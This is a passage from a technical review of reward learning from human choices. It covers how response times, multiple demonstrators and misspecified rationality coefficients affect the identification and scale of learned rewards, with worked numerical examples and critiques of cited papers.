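The model's fit to response times looks less convincing. About 95% of the observed times fell within one standard deviation of the predicted mean. If the predicted spread were correct, that share would be much lower for most distributions, so the spread was probably too wide. An observer who wants to estimate the barrier reliably, and not only predict choices well, would want a closer fit.

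### Pooled answers and ranked times

Many datasets mix answers from people with different preferences, and *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) aims to recover their average reward. Choices alone can give a badly misleading estimate of that average. Suppose two people have barriers at 1, and one prefers A by 3 while the other prefers B by 1. The average preference is 1 in favour of A. But the first person picks A 99.75% of the time and the second picks it 12% of the time, so the pooled share is 56%, which implies a difference of only 0.12. The strong preference counts for too little because a choice rate can't exceed 100%. Dividing the pooled average choice by the pooled average time raises the estimate only to 0.21, because the slow decisions of the person with the weaker preference dominate the average time. Response times contain useful information about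 the mix, but the formula for one person isn't enough to extract it.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) makes weaker assumptions about response times, using only their order, and only within groups where times are comparable, such as the answers of one annotator. The method sorts each group's comparisons from fastest to slowest and trains a reward model so that quicker answers correspond to larger differences in reward. A dummy item with a fixed score of zero sits at the bottom of each ranking, which pushes the chosen option's reward above the rejected option's.

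In tests with simulated response times, the method matched an ordinary choice-only model while using 61 to 83% as much data. Shuffling the times removed this improvement, so the advantage depended on the response times. The other tests replaced response times with annotator agreement for text and simulated returns for control tasks. The results therefore show that the method can use a noisy signal of preference strength, but they don't show how well human response times provide one.

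Using only the order of response times makes the method robust, but it discards the information needed to separate scale from caution. If one annotator takes four times as long as another on every question, their rankings are identical. The dummy item doesn't set the scale either, for the same reason that a zero anchor doesn't. With a single comparison in a group, the loss reduces to that of the standard pairwise model with β = 1. Kaufmann and colleagues note that such rankings can at best identify the reward up to a linear transformation. Their measure of success, the correlation between true and predicted reward differences, is also unaffected by multiplying the learned reward by a positive number.

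### From comparisons to demonstrations

All these methods rely mostly on choices between two options, where response time runs from when the question appears to when the person answers. Decisions in demonstrations rarely have such a clear start and end. A driver keeps moving while deciding, may decide three turns in advance, and can't wait at a junction until the evidence is sufficient. If someone steering a robot arm pauses, the reason could be a hard choice, a stiff joint or planning for the next ten movements. Time can also be part of the reward, so a person may hurry because delay lowers the reward rather than because the choice is easy.

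Even in comparisons, it can be unclear when deliberation begins. Sawarni and colleagues note that the time before deliberation is often treated as constant for images but may depend on the content of a text. A person who takes 40 seconds to compare two long answers has probably spent most of that time reading. An observer with long demonstrations could ask the same person short timed questions and estimate the barrier from those. But the estimate would be useful only if the person is equally cautious in both settings, which is the assumption about β that calibration already requires.

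## Several demonstrators and changing conditions

If two people share a reward function and face the same choice, an observer can compare their rationality from their choices alone. Suppose one picks the better option 88% of the time and the other 73%, which gives log-odds of about 2 and 1. These log-odds equal β times the difference in reward. Since that difference is the same for both people, the first person's β is about twice the second's. The choices don't determine the individual β values, which could be 2 and 1 with a reward difference of 1, or 0.2 and 0.1 with a difference of 10.

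### Ratios of β

Let K demonstrators share reward weights w and have positive coefficients β_1 to β_K. Given enough varied choices, the observer learns the K products β_1w to β_Kw. If w is not zero, dividing the length of each later product by the length of the first gives the K − 1 ratios β_k/β_1, because the length of w cancels. Multiplying w by a positive constant c and dividing every β by c changes none of the products, so the overall scale must still be fixed separately, however many demonstrators there are. Calibrating one demonstrator on a task with a known reward would set the scale for the whole group, if that demonstrator's β were the same in both tasks. In the example above, 1,000 choices from each demonstrator would estimate the ratio of 2 with a standard error of about 0.17.

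The result also holds for sequences of decisions under the maximum-causal-entropy policy. By the formula of Cao and colleagues, the reward behind demonstrator k's policy π_k is τ_k log π_k plus a potential-shaping term. If two demonstrators share a reward and an environment, τ_1 log π_1 − τ_2 log π_2 must be a shaping term. If two pairs of temperatures with different ratios both met this condition, we could combine the two equations to eliminate log π_2, leaving log π_1 equal to a shaping term. A reward of zero would then explain the first demonstrator's behaviour, which is possible only if that demonstrator chooses uniformly at random. Otherwise, only one temperature ratio fits.

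### Learning from noisier teachers

Because errors reveal how far apart two options are in reward, a noisier teacher can be more useful than a careful one. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, use this fact to decide whom to ask. As in calibration, a choice is most informative when β times the difference in reward is about 2.4. With a difference of 2, three teachers compare as follows:

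| Teacher's β | Picks the worse option | Choices needed for a standard error of 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 27% | 510 |
| 1.2 | 8% | 230 |
| 4 | 0.03% | 4,700 |

Barnett and colleagues simulated a restaurant recommender with 21 teachers, whose rationality coefficients (β) were evenly spaced from 0 to 4. Restaurants had three features (cleanliness, vegan options and spiciness) with weights between −10 and 10. For each of 100 random pairs of restaurants, the program selected the teacher whose answer was expected to improve its estimate most. Over 100 repetitions, this worked better than always selecting the most rational teacher, selecting one at random, or always selecting one with β = 1. The most useful β fell as learning went on. Early on, the more rational teachers quickly showed which of two restaurants was better, and later the noisier ones helped to measure how much better it was.

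The program could learn the scale of the weights because it knew every teacher's β. If the teachers' true coefficients were half the stated ones, the same procedure would learn weights half the true size. Scale also accounts for some of the benefit of noisy teachers. When reward is a weighted sum of features, even a perfect teacher reveals the direction of the weights over enough varied comparisons, since each answer rules out some directions, but the program can learn their scale only from teachers who make mistakes. The study measured error in the weights themselves, which includes error in scale. A program that only recommends the best restaurant needs just the direction, so the most rational teachers might still be the best ones to ask for that purpose.

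### When people want different things

All of this assumes that the demonstrators share a reward, which an observer can partly test. If one person's product is (3, 4) and another's is (1.5, 2), the two are parallel, so the two people could share a reward and have a β ratio of 2. If the second product is (1.5, 0.5), the two are not parallel, and no β ratio is consistent with a shared reward. With d features and K people, the observer learns Kd numbers, while a shared reward with separate coefficients has only K + d − 1 free parameters. That leaves (K − 1)(d − 1) restrictions to check, which is zero when there is only one feature.

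Passing the test doesn't show that the people care equally, because the products would also be parallel if the people were equally noisy but cared by different amounts.

Choice modellers have argued for years about whether they can separate the two in a large population. Their surveys ask each person too few questions to estimate that person's weights well, so they estimate how the weights vary across people, in what they call a mixed logit model. In 2010 Fiebig and colleagues proposed the generalised multinomial logit model, which gives person n the following coefficient on attribute k:

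b_nk = β_n μ_k + (g + (1 − g)β_n) d_nk

Here μ_k is the average taste, d_nk is the person's deviation from it, and g is a number between 0 and 1. The scale β_n follows a lognormal distribution with an average of 1. Many applications set g to 0, which makes the coefficient scale times taste, or β_n(μ_k + d_nk). Researchers often interpret the spread of β_n as differences in noise and the spread of d_nk as differences in taste.

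In *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, Hess and Rose conclude that they cannot. The choices identify only the distribution of b_nk, and the model separates scale from taste by assuming a differently shaped distribution for each. The product of a lognormal and a normal variable has a more flexible distribution than a normal variable, so the model may fit better for that reason alone.

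They tested this on 17,020 choices by 2,197 Danish travellers between two routes that differed in time and cost. For each assumption about tastes, they compared the fit with and without a random scale:

| Assumed tastes for time and cost | Gain in log-likelihood from adding a random scale |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent | 296.1 |
| Normal, correlated | 306.7 |
| Lognormal, independent | 136.4 |
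| Lognormal, correlated | 2.8 |

The product of two lognormal variables is also lognormal, so the random scale in the last row adds nothing that correlated tastes could not already describe. Hess and Rose attribute the remaining gain to simulation error. The estimated spread of the scale was 1.86 with independent lognormal tastes and indistinguishable from zero with correlated ones. How much the travellers seem to differ in noise therefore depends on what the analyst assumes about their tastes.

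Attributing all variation to scale can also distort the shared reward. When Hess and Rose gave everyone the same relative tastes and let only the scale vary, the fit improved by 1,121 over a model with no variation, but the implied value of an hour fell from 38 Danish kroner to 9. The model with correlated lognormal tastes fitted better by a further 931, so differences in scale alone explained these choices poorly.

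Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, explain why the scale parameter so often looks significant. Differences in scale make all of a person's coefficients larger or smaller together, but coefficients can also be correlated for other reasons. For example, consumers who respond strongly to rebates on efficient appliances also tend to respond strongly to cheap loans, while people who dislike borrowing may want only the rebate. A correlation of 0.3 between the two coefficients would combine all these influences with any difference in scale. A mixed logit with ten coefficients can have 45 separate correlations. The generalised model, as researchers usually apply it, has one parameter for all of them, so that parameter can reflect correlation from other sources as well as scale.

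The critics seem clearly right about identification. If each person's choices reveal only a product, adding more people only reveals more products. Fiebig and colleagues can still claim that their model describes variation compactly and often fits well, though according to Hess and Rose they concede that it can be seen as just a more flexible distribution. The critics claim only that these models can't measure differences in how noisy people are, not that people are equally noisy.

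Researchers can test the weaker claim that the correlations look as they would if scale were their only source. They can compare the one-parameter pattern of correlation with an unrestricted one, keeping the distribution of each coefficient the same. If the data reject the pattern, scale can't be the only source. If they don't, Hess and Train allow researchers to conclude only the weaker claim, and a small sample might fail to reject even that when it is false. They cite Keane and Wasi (2013), who studied ten datasets and found that the best-fitting restriction varied between them.

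### Annotators with different characteristics

Hess and Rose exempt models that tie scale to something measured, such as a person's characteristics or the difficulty of the survey, though they warn that such models can also pick up differences in taste. Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, apply a model of this kind to people who compare pairs of chatbot answers. The annotators share one reward, a weighted sum of text features, and an annotator with characteristics x has the coefficient

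β(x) = h₀(x) + a · h(x)

where h₀ and h are known functions of the characteristics and the observer estimates the list of numbers a along with the reward weights. The coefficient on h₀ is always 1, and this is the normalisation.

Liu and colleagues require that h₀ is neither zero everywhere nor a combination of the functions in h. If h contained a copy of h₀ with coefficient a₁, the two terms would sum to (1 + a₁)h₀. The observer could then offset a doubling of every β by changing a, so the scale would be undetermined.

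The convention also determines which answers count as good, because β(x) can be negative in the model for annotators who tend to prefer worse answers. Suppose h₀ is 1 for everyone, so an annotator in the baseline group has a β of 1. If people in that group preferred worse answers, with a true β of −1, the best fit would reverse the sign of every reward. The baseline therefore needs to be a group the observer trusts.

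To fit the model, Liu and colleagues alternate small gradient steps on the reward weights and on a. Without the fixed coefficient, this procedure could stop anywhere on a line of equally good fits. Their printed update formulas leave out h₀, presumably by mistake, since a program that followed them literally would bring the ambiguity back. They prove that the estimates converge if the search starts close enough to the truth and the two sets of parameters interact only weakly. The squared error then shrinks to a remainder proportional to 1/n, where n is the number of comparisons. Their confidence intervals for rewards are wider than those of a model with a known β because they include the uncertainty about a.

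In simulations, the 95% intervals for the parameters contained the true values 95.8% of the time with 200 comparisons and 95.2% with 600. The intervals were therefore well calibrated but very wide. Even with 600 comparisons, their average width was 1.26, although the true parameters lay between 0.25 and 0.5.

Liu and colleagues then used 42,306 comparisons from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. They estimate that β is 0.283 higher for people aged 55 to 64 than for the baseline group, and 0.203 higher for people somewhat familiar with language models. For fluent English speakers, it is only 0.009 higher. They interpret these coefficients as differences in rationality, or reliability. But older people might have stronger preferences about chatbot answers, which would also raise their estimated β.

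Differences in taste are a more serious problem. Suppose most annotators care only about accuracy and one cares only about brevity, with a β of 5. If accuracy and brevity vary independently, this person's choices are unrelated to the shared reward, so the best-fitting β for them is zero, the value for someone who chooses at random, even though they are very consistent. A group's coefficient therefore partly measures how much its members agree with everyone else. Weighting annotators by such a coefficient would further reduce the influence of people with unusual tastes.

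The confidence intervals also look too narrow. The interval for men is 0.050 to 0.057. By the paper's formula, 42,306 comparisons could give such a narrow interval only if the rewards of two answers typically differed by about 5 or more, but the four rewards Liu and colleagues print lie between −0.1 and 1.4. Each person also made about 28 comparisons, which all reflect that person's tastes, so they are not independent evidence about the group.

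### One person in different conditions

The argument about two people also applies to one person at two times. If someone answers the same questions in the morning and late at night, and their log-odds fall from 2 to 1, their β has halved, provided they still care as much about the answers. Repeating identical questions is a simple way to measure the effect of fatigue or time pressure. The same method would work for comparing a person's β across types of feedback if the reward differences were the same in each.

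In a sequence of decisions, β may vary from state to state. For example, a driver can be careful at a motorway junction and careless in familiar streets. Suppose the demonstrator maximises expected reward plus τ(s) times the entropy of the choice made in state s, where τ(s) is the temperature in that state. Replacing τ with τ(s) in the formula of Cao and colleagues then gives the rewards that fit, so any choice of positive temperatures can fit the behaviour exactly. With 100 states, there are 100 unknown temperatures instead of one, and setting the overall scale removes only one of these unknowns. A driver who picks the better exit 88% of the time at the motorway junction and 73% of the time in town may be twice as careful on the motorway, or may have twice as much at stake there.

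The observer can recover the ratios if the reward is a weighted sum of minutes and pounds with the same weights in every state. Each state then acts like another demonstrator with the same reward, so the observer can compare how strongly the driver responds to a minute in the two places. The comparison fails if a minute actually matters more on the motorway, perhaps because the driver takes the motorway to work.

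### A separate β for each feature

People can also be careful about one aspect of a task and careless about another. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe someone who teaches a robot arm to carry a coffee cup across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at varying distances. To model this, they give each feature φ_i its own coefficient, so that the probability of a trajectory ξ is proportional to

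exp(Σ β_i w_i φ_i(ξ))

Demonstrations now determine only the separate products β_i w_i, so they don't identify even the direction of the reward. Suppose the products are 4 for an upright cup and 1 for distance from the laptop. The weights could be (4, 1) with equal care for both, (1, 1) with four times as much care for the cup, or (1, 4) with sixteen times as much care for the cup. Behaviour is the same in all three cases, although distance from the laptop matters less than the upright cup in the first case and more in the last. Fixing the length of the weight vector doesn't help, because the ratios between the β_i are still unknown. If some β_i is zero, the demonstrations contain no information about w_i.

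Merker and colleagues address the problem by having the robot ask for more demonstrations. The robot first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations and compares this with simulations in which the feature is either pursued or ignored. High variation suggests that the person was indifferent to the feature or wasn't paying attention to it. A language model removes features that are probably irrelevant to the task. The robot then names the feature it is unsure about and asks the person to repeat the task with that feature in mind.

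To combine the two sets of demonstrations, the method assigns the β values. For the new demonstrations, it gives the named features a high value and the others a low one, and for the original demonstrations it does the reverse. Merker and colleagues chose the two values by tuning them on simulated people. These assigned values make the direction of the reward identifiable. If the request makes someone attend to the laptop twice as strongly as the high value assumes, the laptop's estimated weight will be about twice as large as it should be relative to the other weights.

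In simulations with ten initial demonstrations and up to five new ones, the method generally recovered more of the reward than asking about randomly chosen features. Twelve people then taught a real robot arm. Performance under the learned reward, measured as a share of the range between the worst and best test trajectories, rose by 0.021 when the robot named the neglected feature. It fell by 0.018 when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 0.016 when it showed what it had learned before asking. Naming the feature evidently helped, although the gain was small. But the researchers had told the participants beforehand that all four features mattered, and the robot always named the right one. The study therefore did not test whether the method can distinguish a feature people don't care about from one they neglected.

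### Demonstrators who are consistently wrong

A low β describes someone who makes random mistakes, but it poorly describes someone who makes the same mistake every time. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) uses this to construct a counterexample to maximum-entropy methods that fix each person's temperature in advance. The observer has a declared upper limit on how far each demonstrator's average reward falls short of the best. The method converts each limit to a β and then fits a single shared reward.

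There is one state with two actions, A and B, and A is better. One good demonstrator picks A 90% of the time, and m bad ones always pick B. Let D be the reward of A minus the reward of B, which the normalisation keeps between −1 and 1. Suppose the method assigns a β of 5 to the good demonstrator and 0.5 to the others. With s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)), the log-likelihood is

0.9 log s(5D) + 0.1 log s(−5D) + m log s(−0.5D)

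With eight bad demonstrators, the estimate of D is 0. A ninth makes it negative, so the method ranks B as better, and with nineteen it falls below −0.5. If the bad demonstrators have a smaller β, it takes more of them to make the estimate negative, but enough of them will do so for any positive β.

Kim and colleagues propose keeping every reward under which each demonstrator falls short by no more than their declared level. If the good demonstrator's level is 0.1, B can't be better than A by more than 0.11, because this demonstrator picks A 90% of the time and would otherwise lose more than 0.1 on average. The bad demonstrators have a level of 1, which excludes nothing, so it doesn't matter how many there are. The method still allows D = 0, and it depends on the declared levels being correct.

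Estimating the β values along with the reward would not fix the maximum-entropy method. No positive β makes someone always choose the worse action, so the likelihood favours rewards under which the consistent people are right. Even one bad demonstrator who always chooses B is therefore enough to make the method favour the wrong reward. If B is better, an enormous β for that person and a β of zero for the good demonstrator give a log-likelihood of −0.69. If A is better, the highest possible log-likelihood is −1.02. Allowing negative β values would not identify the reward either, because reversing the reward and the sign of every β leaves the predictions unchanged. In this example, setting β to zero for anyone whose declared level permits any behaviour at all would work.

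The same problem appeared in a larger test, in which Kim and colleagues simulated a grid with 20 shortcuts and demonstrators who each knew about only one of them. They measured how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under the learned reward. As the number of demonstrators rose from 1 to 20, this shortfall fell from 0.389 to 0.043 with their method, but only from 0.564 to 0.550 with the maximum-entropy method, which used β = 1 for everyone. With all 20 demonstrators, 19 walk past any given shortcut every time, and under the maximum-entropy model this is evidence that the shortcut is not worth taking. A β that varied by state could discount each person's choices at the shortcuts they don't know, but the observer would need another way to identify those shortcuts.

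## When a wrong temperature only rescales the reward and when it changes its direction

Many methods fix β in advance, often at 1, instead of estimating it. If the learned reward can be of any size, a wrong β changes only that size. If a constraint or a prior restricts the size, the error distorts the relative weights instead. This distinction reconciles published results that seem to conflict. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to any error in β, but their theorem assumes that the learned reward can be of any size. In some experiments, including those of Ghosal and colleagues described in the next section, a wrong β seriously damages the learned reward.

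### What the robustness theorems prove

Skalse and Abate treat a choice model as a function that turns each reward function into a policy. The demonstrator follows one such function, g, and the observer assumes another, f. Given unlimited data, the observer finds a reward that produces the demonstrator's policy under f. The model f is robust to g if every reward the observer could find this way ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward. For example, if one way of driving to work earns more on average than another under the true reward, it must also earn more under the learned one.

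The definition also requires that f and g differ, that f would give the right order if it were correct, and that f can produce every policy that g can. Without the last condition, the observer could see behaviour that no reward explains under f.

Two rewards rank all policies the same way exactly when they differ only by a positive multiple, by potential shaping, or by moving reward between an action's possible outcomes without changing its average. Skalse and Abate use this to show that the Boltzmann-rational model is robust to Boltzmann-rational demonstrators with any other positive β, and to no other demonstrators. The maximum-causal-entropy model is likewise robust only to a wrong entropy weight.

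*Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) replaces the yes-or-no test with a distance between rewards. The distance is 0 when two rewards order policies identically, about 0.5 when they are unrelated and 1 when they give opposite orders. It stays at 0 no matter how wrong β is.

Skalse and Abate call β a temperature, although it multiplies the values. Their τ is the transition function, the rule for how actions lead to new states. When they prove that the standard models are not robust to a wrong τ, they mean a false belief about the environment, not a wrong temperature.

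An error in the discount factor γ is just as serious in the worst case. Suppose potential shaping gives one state a potential of 1,000. If γ is 0.95, the extra reward for entering the state and the penalty for leaving it cancel exactly, so an observer who assumes 0.95 can't rule this shaping out. If γ is really 0.94, each visit earns an extra 10. Since the potential could be larger, even a tiny error in γ can leave the learned reward unrelated to the true one.

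A wrong temperature still only rescales the reward if the demonstrator's β depends on their reward function, as long as β is the same in every state. For example, the demonstrator described earlier who always loses 0.27 on average has a β of 1 when two options differ by 1, and 0.36 when they differ by 10. An observer who assumes β = 1 in both cases learns differences of 1 and 3.6. Both learned rewards rank the options correctly, but the second choice seems only 3.6 times as important as the first, although it is actually ten times as important.

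But the observer's assumed β has to be constant. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) includes this condition when it restates the theorems. If the observer instead assumed that β equals 1 divided by the length of the weights, the product of β and the weights would always have length one, as it does when an observer sets β to 1 and forces the weights to have length one.

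### Why the error becomes a change of scale

Let the demonstrator have reward R and coefficient β_true, and let the observer assume β_assumed. The Boltzmann-rational policy depends on β_true × Q*, so the observer needs a reward whose optimal values, multiplied by β_assumed, equal β_true × Q*. Optimal values are proportional to the reward, so

R_learned = (β_true/β_assumed) × R

fits exactly. Any other reward that fits differs from this one only by potential shaping or by moving reward between outcomes, and neither changes the order of policies.

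The formula also holds for the maximum-causal-entropy policy, because the temperature changes by the same factor as the reward. (The printed proof for this case multiplies the entropy weight by the scale factor where it should divide, but the conclusion still holds.)

Assuming a β of 8 when the true value is 2 shrinks every learned reward to a quarter of its true size. This matters only if someone later weighs the reward against something on another scale, such as the cost of fuel.

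The argument has four premises:

- The demonstrator chooses as the model describes, apart from the value of β.
- The learned reward can be of any size.
- The data are ample.
- One β applies to the whole record.

### Holding the reward's size fixed

The effect of a wrong β is easiest to see when a convention fixes the size of the reward and the observer also fixes β. Suppose a person answers two questions many times each. Each question offers two options that are identical except that one has an extra feature, and each question tests a different feature. The person's weights on the two features are 0.8 and 0.6, and their β is 2. The log-odds of picking the better option are 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 for the first question and 2 × 0.6 = 1.2 for the second, so the person picks it 83.2% and 76.9% of the time.

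If the weights can be of any size, the observer fits 1.6/β and 1.2/β, and the second weight is always 0.75 times the first. Now suppose the observer forces the weights to have length one. Let p_i be the observed frequency for question i and s(x) = 1/(1 + exp(−x)). The observer then maximises

Σ [p_i log s(βw_i) + (1 − p_i) log s(−βw_i)], with w_1² + w_2² = 1

At the maximum, the slope of the log-likelihood must be parallel to the weights, so that

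(p_1 − s(βw_1))/w_1 = (p_2 − s(βw_2))/w_2

When β is 2, both sides are zero at the true weights. Solving the equation numerically for other values gives:

| Assumed β | Weights of any size | Weights of length one | Ratio at length one | Predicted choice of the better option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (3.2, 2.4) | (0.78, 0.63) | 0.81 | 59.6%, 57.8% |
| 1 | (1.6, 1.2) | (0.78, 0.63) | 0.80 | 68.6%, 65.1% |
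| 2 | (0.8, 0.6) | (0.8, 0.6) | 0.75 | 83.2%, 76.9% |
| 4 | (0.4, 0.3) | (0.92, 0.40) | 0.43 | 97.5%, 83.0% |
| 8 | (0.2, 0.15) | (0.985, 0.17) | 0.17 | 99.96%, 79.8% |

Underestimating β does little harm here. The model predicts too many errors on both questions, and more weight on either feature would improve the fit. As the assumed β approaches zero, both predictions approach 50%, and the weights become proportional to how far the observed frequencies exceed 50%. They exceed it by 33.2 and 26.9 percentage points, so the ratio of the weights never rises above 0.81.

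Overestimating β is much worse. With β = 8, the best free weights have a length of only 0.25, and the observer must increase it to 1. The extra weight makes the model overconfident, so each error by the person lowers the log-likelihood by roughly β times the weight. The person errs on 16.8% of answers to the first question and 23.1% of answers to the second, so adding weight to the first feature lowers the log-likelihood less. Putting the extra length into one feature also takes less total weight, because (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) both have length 1 but sum to 1 and 1.41. The best fit therefore keeps the second weight close to its free value of 0.15 and puts almost all the extra length into the first. As the assumed β grows, the ratio of the second weight to the first falls towards zero.

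The size of the distortion depends on how the weights are constrained. If they must sum to one instead, assuming β = 8 gives a ratio of 0.49.

A numerical search can do worse than the table suggests. With β = 8 and weights of length one, the likelihood has a second, lower peak at about (0.27, 0.96). A search that stops there will give the second feature about 3.6 times the weight of the first, when its true weight is smaller than the first's.

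The poor fit is easy to detect. The average log-likelihood for one answer to each question is −0.99 with free weights and −1.39 for a coin toss. With β = 8 and weights of length one, it is −1.87, so the fitted model predicts the person's choices worse than a coin toss.

The robustness theorem doesn't apply to this example because the observer's model can't reproduce the person's policy. The product of β and the true weights has length 2, while every product the observer can consider has length 8. Skalse and Abate do extend their theorem to restricted sets of rewards, such as weighted sums of features. That restriction is harmless because any multiple of a weighted sum is also a weighted sum.

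When each weight has an upper limit, assuming too low a β is instead the error that can change the reward's direction. Suppose no weight may exceed 1. With β = 8, the best weights are (0.2, 0.15), which are within the limit. With β = 1, they would be (1.6, 1.2), so both stop at 1 and the two features appear equally important.

Combining a wrong β with a known reward can also lead to wrong decisions. Suppose the observer knows that staying put is worth 1, and the person values reaching a goal at 3. If the true β is 1, the log-odds of choosing the goal are 2. An observer who assumes β = 4 infers a reward difference of 0.5 and values the goal at 1.5. A machine that uses this estimate would stay put rather than take an even chance of reaching the goal or getting 0, because it values that chance at 0.75. The person would value the same chance at 1.5 and prefer it to staying put.

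### Priors, penalties and small samples

Without a prior or penalty, a wrong β only rescales the estimated weights, whatever the sample size, because fitting the same demonstrations gives the same product of β and the weights for every assumed β. A small sample may give a poor estimate of the ratio of the weights, but a better guess at β would not improve that estimate.

A prior on the weights changes this, because it depends on the weights themselves rather than on their product with β. Suppose the observer assumes β = 8 and has a normal prior on the length of the weight vector, with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1. Ignoring sampling error, ten answers to each question give a ratio of 0.21, not much better than forcing the length to be one. A thousand answers to each give 0.74, because the prior then has little effect.

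Penalizing large weights makes underestimating β more harmful than overestimating it, because a low β requires larger weights to explain the same choices. A common method for discarding irrelevant features subtracts a multiple of the summed absolute weights from the log-likelihood. With a multiple of 3 and ten answers to each question, an observer who assumes β = 1 gives the second feature a weight of zero, although its true weight is three-quarters of the first feature's. An observer who assumes β = 8 estimates the ratio of the second weight to the first as 0.74. With a thousand answers to each question, both observers' ratios are very close to 0.75. Penalizing the squared weights instead distorts the ratio less, and in this example it stays between 0.75 and 0.81.

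The theorem also needs ample data, for a reason unrelated to β. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous choice model can guarantee a roughly correct reward when the observed policy is slightly wrong, as it always is in a finite sample. This is because a reward can be scaled down until the person chooses almost at random. Reversing the reward then hardly changes the policy, although the two rewards give opposite orderings.

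This is a worst-case result, and people with clear preferences are far from the worst case. Still, it means the theorem about β can't guarantee the right order from any particular number of demonstrations.

### When β changes during the record

A person whose attention comes and goes has no single β. Suppose one pair of options differs in reward by 3 and another by 1, and the person's β is 2 half the time and 0.2 the other half. Overall, they pick the better option 82.2% of the time in the first pair and 71.5% in the second. The log-odds are 1.53 and 0.92, so an observer who fits a single β concludes that the first difference is only 1.7 times the second, rather than 3 times. Changing the assumed β doesn't help, because it multiplies both inferred differences by the same number. Lapses of attention make large differences look smaller relative to small ones, because a person who is hardly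 paying attention makes mistakes even when much is at stake.

The errors can be larger if β differs between features, as it did for the person who watched the coffee cup and neglected the laptop. If β were 1 for the first question and 4 for the second, the person in the two-feature example would seem to care three times as much about the second feature as about the first.

If the observer needs only the best action in each state, the Boltzmann-rational model works for a much wider range of demonstrators. Skalse and Abate show that, with an unrestricted reward, it recovers the right optimal policies from any demonstrator who has some chance of taking every action and takes the best actions most often. A driver who is careful at motorway junctions and careless in town can meet this condition. The learned reward will favour the correct turn in both places but exaggerate how much the junctions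 matter. This could mislead a machine that has to give up a good turn in one place to make a good turn in another. Under the maximum-causal-entropy model, the most likely action is not always the best one, so the same guarantee does not hold.

### When the choice model is wrong

An error in the form of the choice model can change the reward's direction even if β is right. In a version of the two-step example, stopping is worth 0.9, while continuing earns nothing immediately and leads to a choice between 1 and 0. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with β = 1 values continuing at 1, so the log-odds of continuing are 0.1. At the second choice, they pick the better option 73.1% of the time.

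Suppose the observer assumes the maximum-causal-entropy policy with τ = 1 and correctly sets the immediate reward for continuing and the worse final reward to 0. From the second choice, the observer then infers that the better final option is worth 1. But under this model the value of continuing includes a bonus for having two options, which brings it to 1.313. To explain why the demonstrator stops almost half the time, the observer has to value stopping at 1.213.

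A machine that maximised the learned reward would stop and earn 0.9, although continuing would earn 1. Assuming a different τ would multiply both learned rewards by the same number, so the machine would still stop.

### How large the reward error can be

Real people depart from the noisy choice model in many ways. In *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) prove one discouraging and one encouraging result about whether a nearly correct human model gives a nearly correct reward. They measure the model's error with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the person's actions, of the log of the ratio between the action's probability under the person's true policy and its probability under the model.

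Hong and colleagues show that when actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an observer with an almost correct model of a person can still infer a very wrong reward. For any assumed model and any set of demonstrations, they construct a person whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model, but for whom the squared error in the inferred reward parameters exceeds half the largest squared distance between any two allowed parameter vectors.

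In one example, the action and the reward parameter θ are both between 0 and 1. When θ is near 0, low actions earn more, and when it is near 1, high actions do. The true θ is near 0, but the person greatly overvalues a range of actions right next to 1. The range is so narrow that the person's policy is almost the same as the observer's model of it. If the only demonstration happens to fall in that range, the observer infers a θ near 1.

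Such a demonstration is the person's most likely action, but actions very close to it are far less likely, and the person would hardly ever choose from so narrow a range. The construction also places the bias exactly at the recorded actions, which Hong and colleagues reasonably regard as unlikely in practice.

The encouraging result has two main conditions. A unique set of parameters must fit the data best under the true model. The policies must also be strongly log-concave, which means that the log-probability of every action curves downwards as the reward parameters change, at a rate of at least some positive constant c. Hong and colleagues then prove that

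average squared error in the parameters ≤ (2/c) × KL divergence

where the divergence is an average over the states the person visits, at the true reward. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error.

With ample data the reason is simple. Measure the model's misfit by the average of minus the log-probability it gives to the person's actions. At the true parameters, the misfit exceeds the lowest value that any model could achieve by exactly the KL divergence. The fitted parameters can't do better than that lowest value, so moving from them to the true parameters raises the misfit by at most the KL divergence. Since the misfit curves upwards at a rate of at least c, it also rises by at least c/2 times the squared distance. (The printed proof takes a longer route and misidentifies one average as a KL divergence, but this shorter argument doesn't need that step.)

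A wrong β is one such error in the human model. Take the first question from the two-feature example, where the true weight is 0.8 and the true β is 2, and let the weight be free. For c, use the lowest curvature between the fitted weight and the true one:

| Assumed β | Fitted weight | KL divergence | Squared error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.053 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| 8 | 0.2 | 0.624 | 0.36 | 12 |

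The bound is close to the actual error when β is too low, but very loose when β is too high. A model with β = 8 predicts almost no mistakes at the true weight, so its curvature there is small compared with its misfit.

More importantly, the squared error counts a harmless change of scale as an error. With both features and free weights, assuming β = 1 gives (1.6, 1.2), which has the right ratio but a squared distance of 1 from the truth. Assuming β = 8 with weights of length one gives a squared distance of only 0.22, although the ratio is badly wrong. Skalse and Abate make the same criticism in general terms, noting that two rewards can be far apart and still order all policies identically, or be very close together and order them in opposite ways.

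The proof doesn't cover weights constrained to length one. It requires the gradient of the log-likelihood to be zero at the fitted parameters, which is not true when the constraint rules out the best unconstrained fit.

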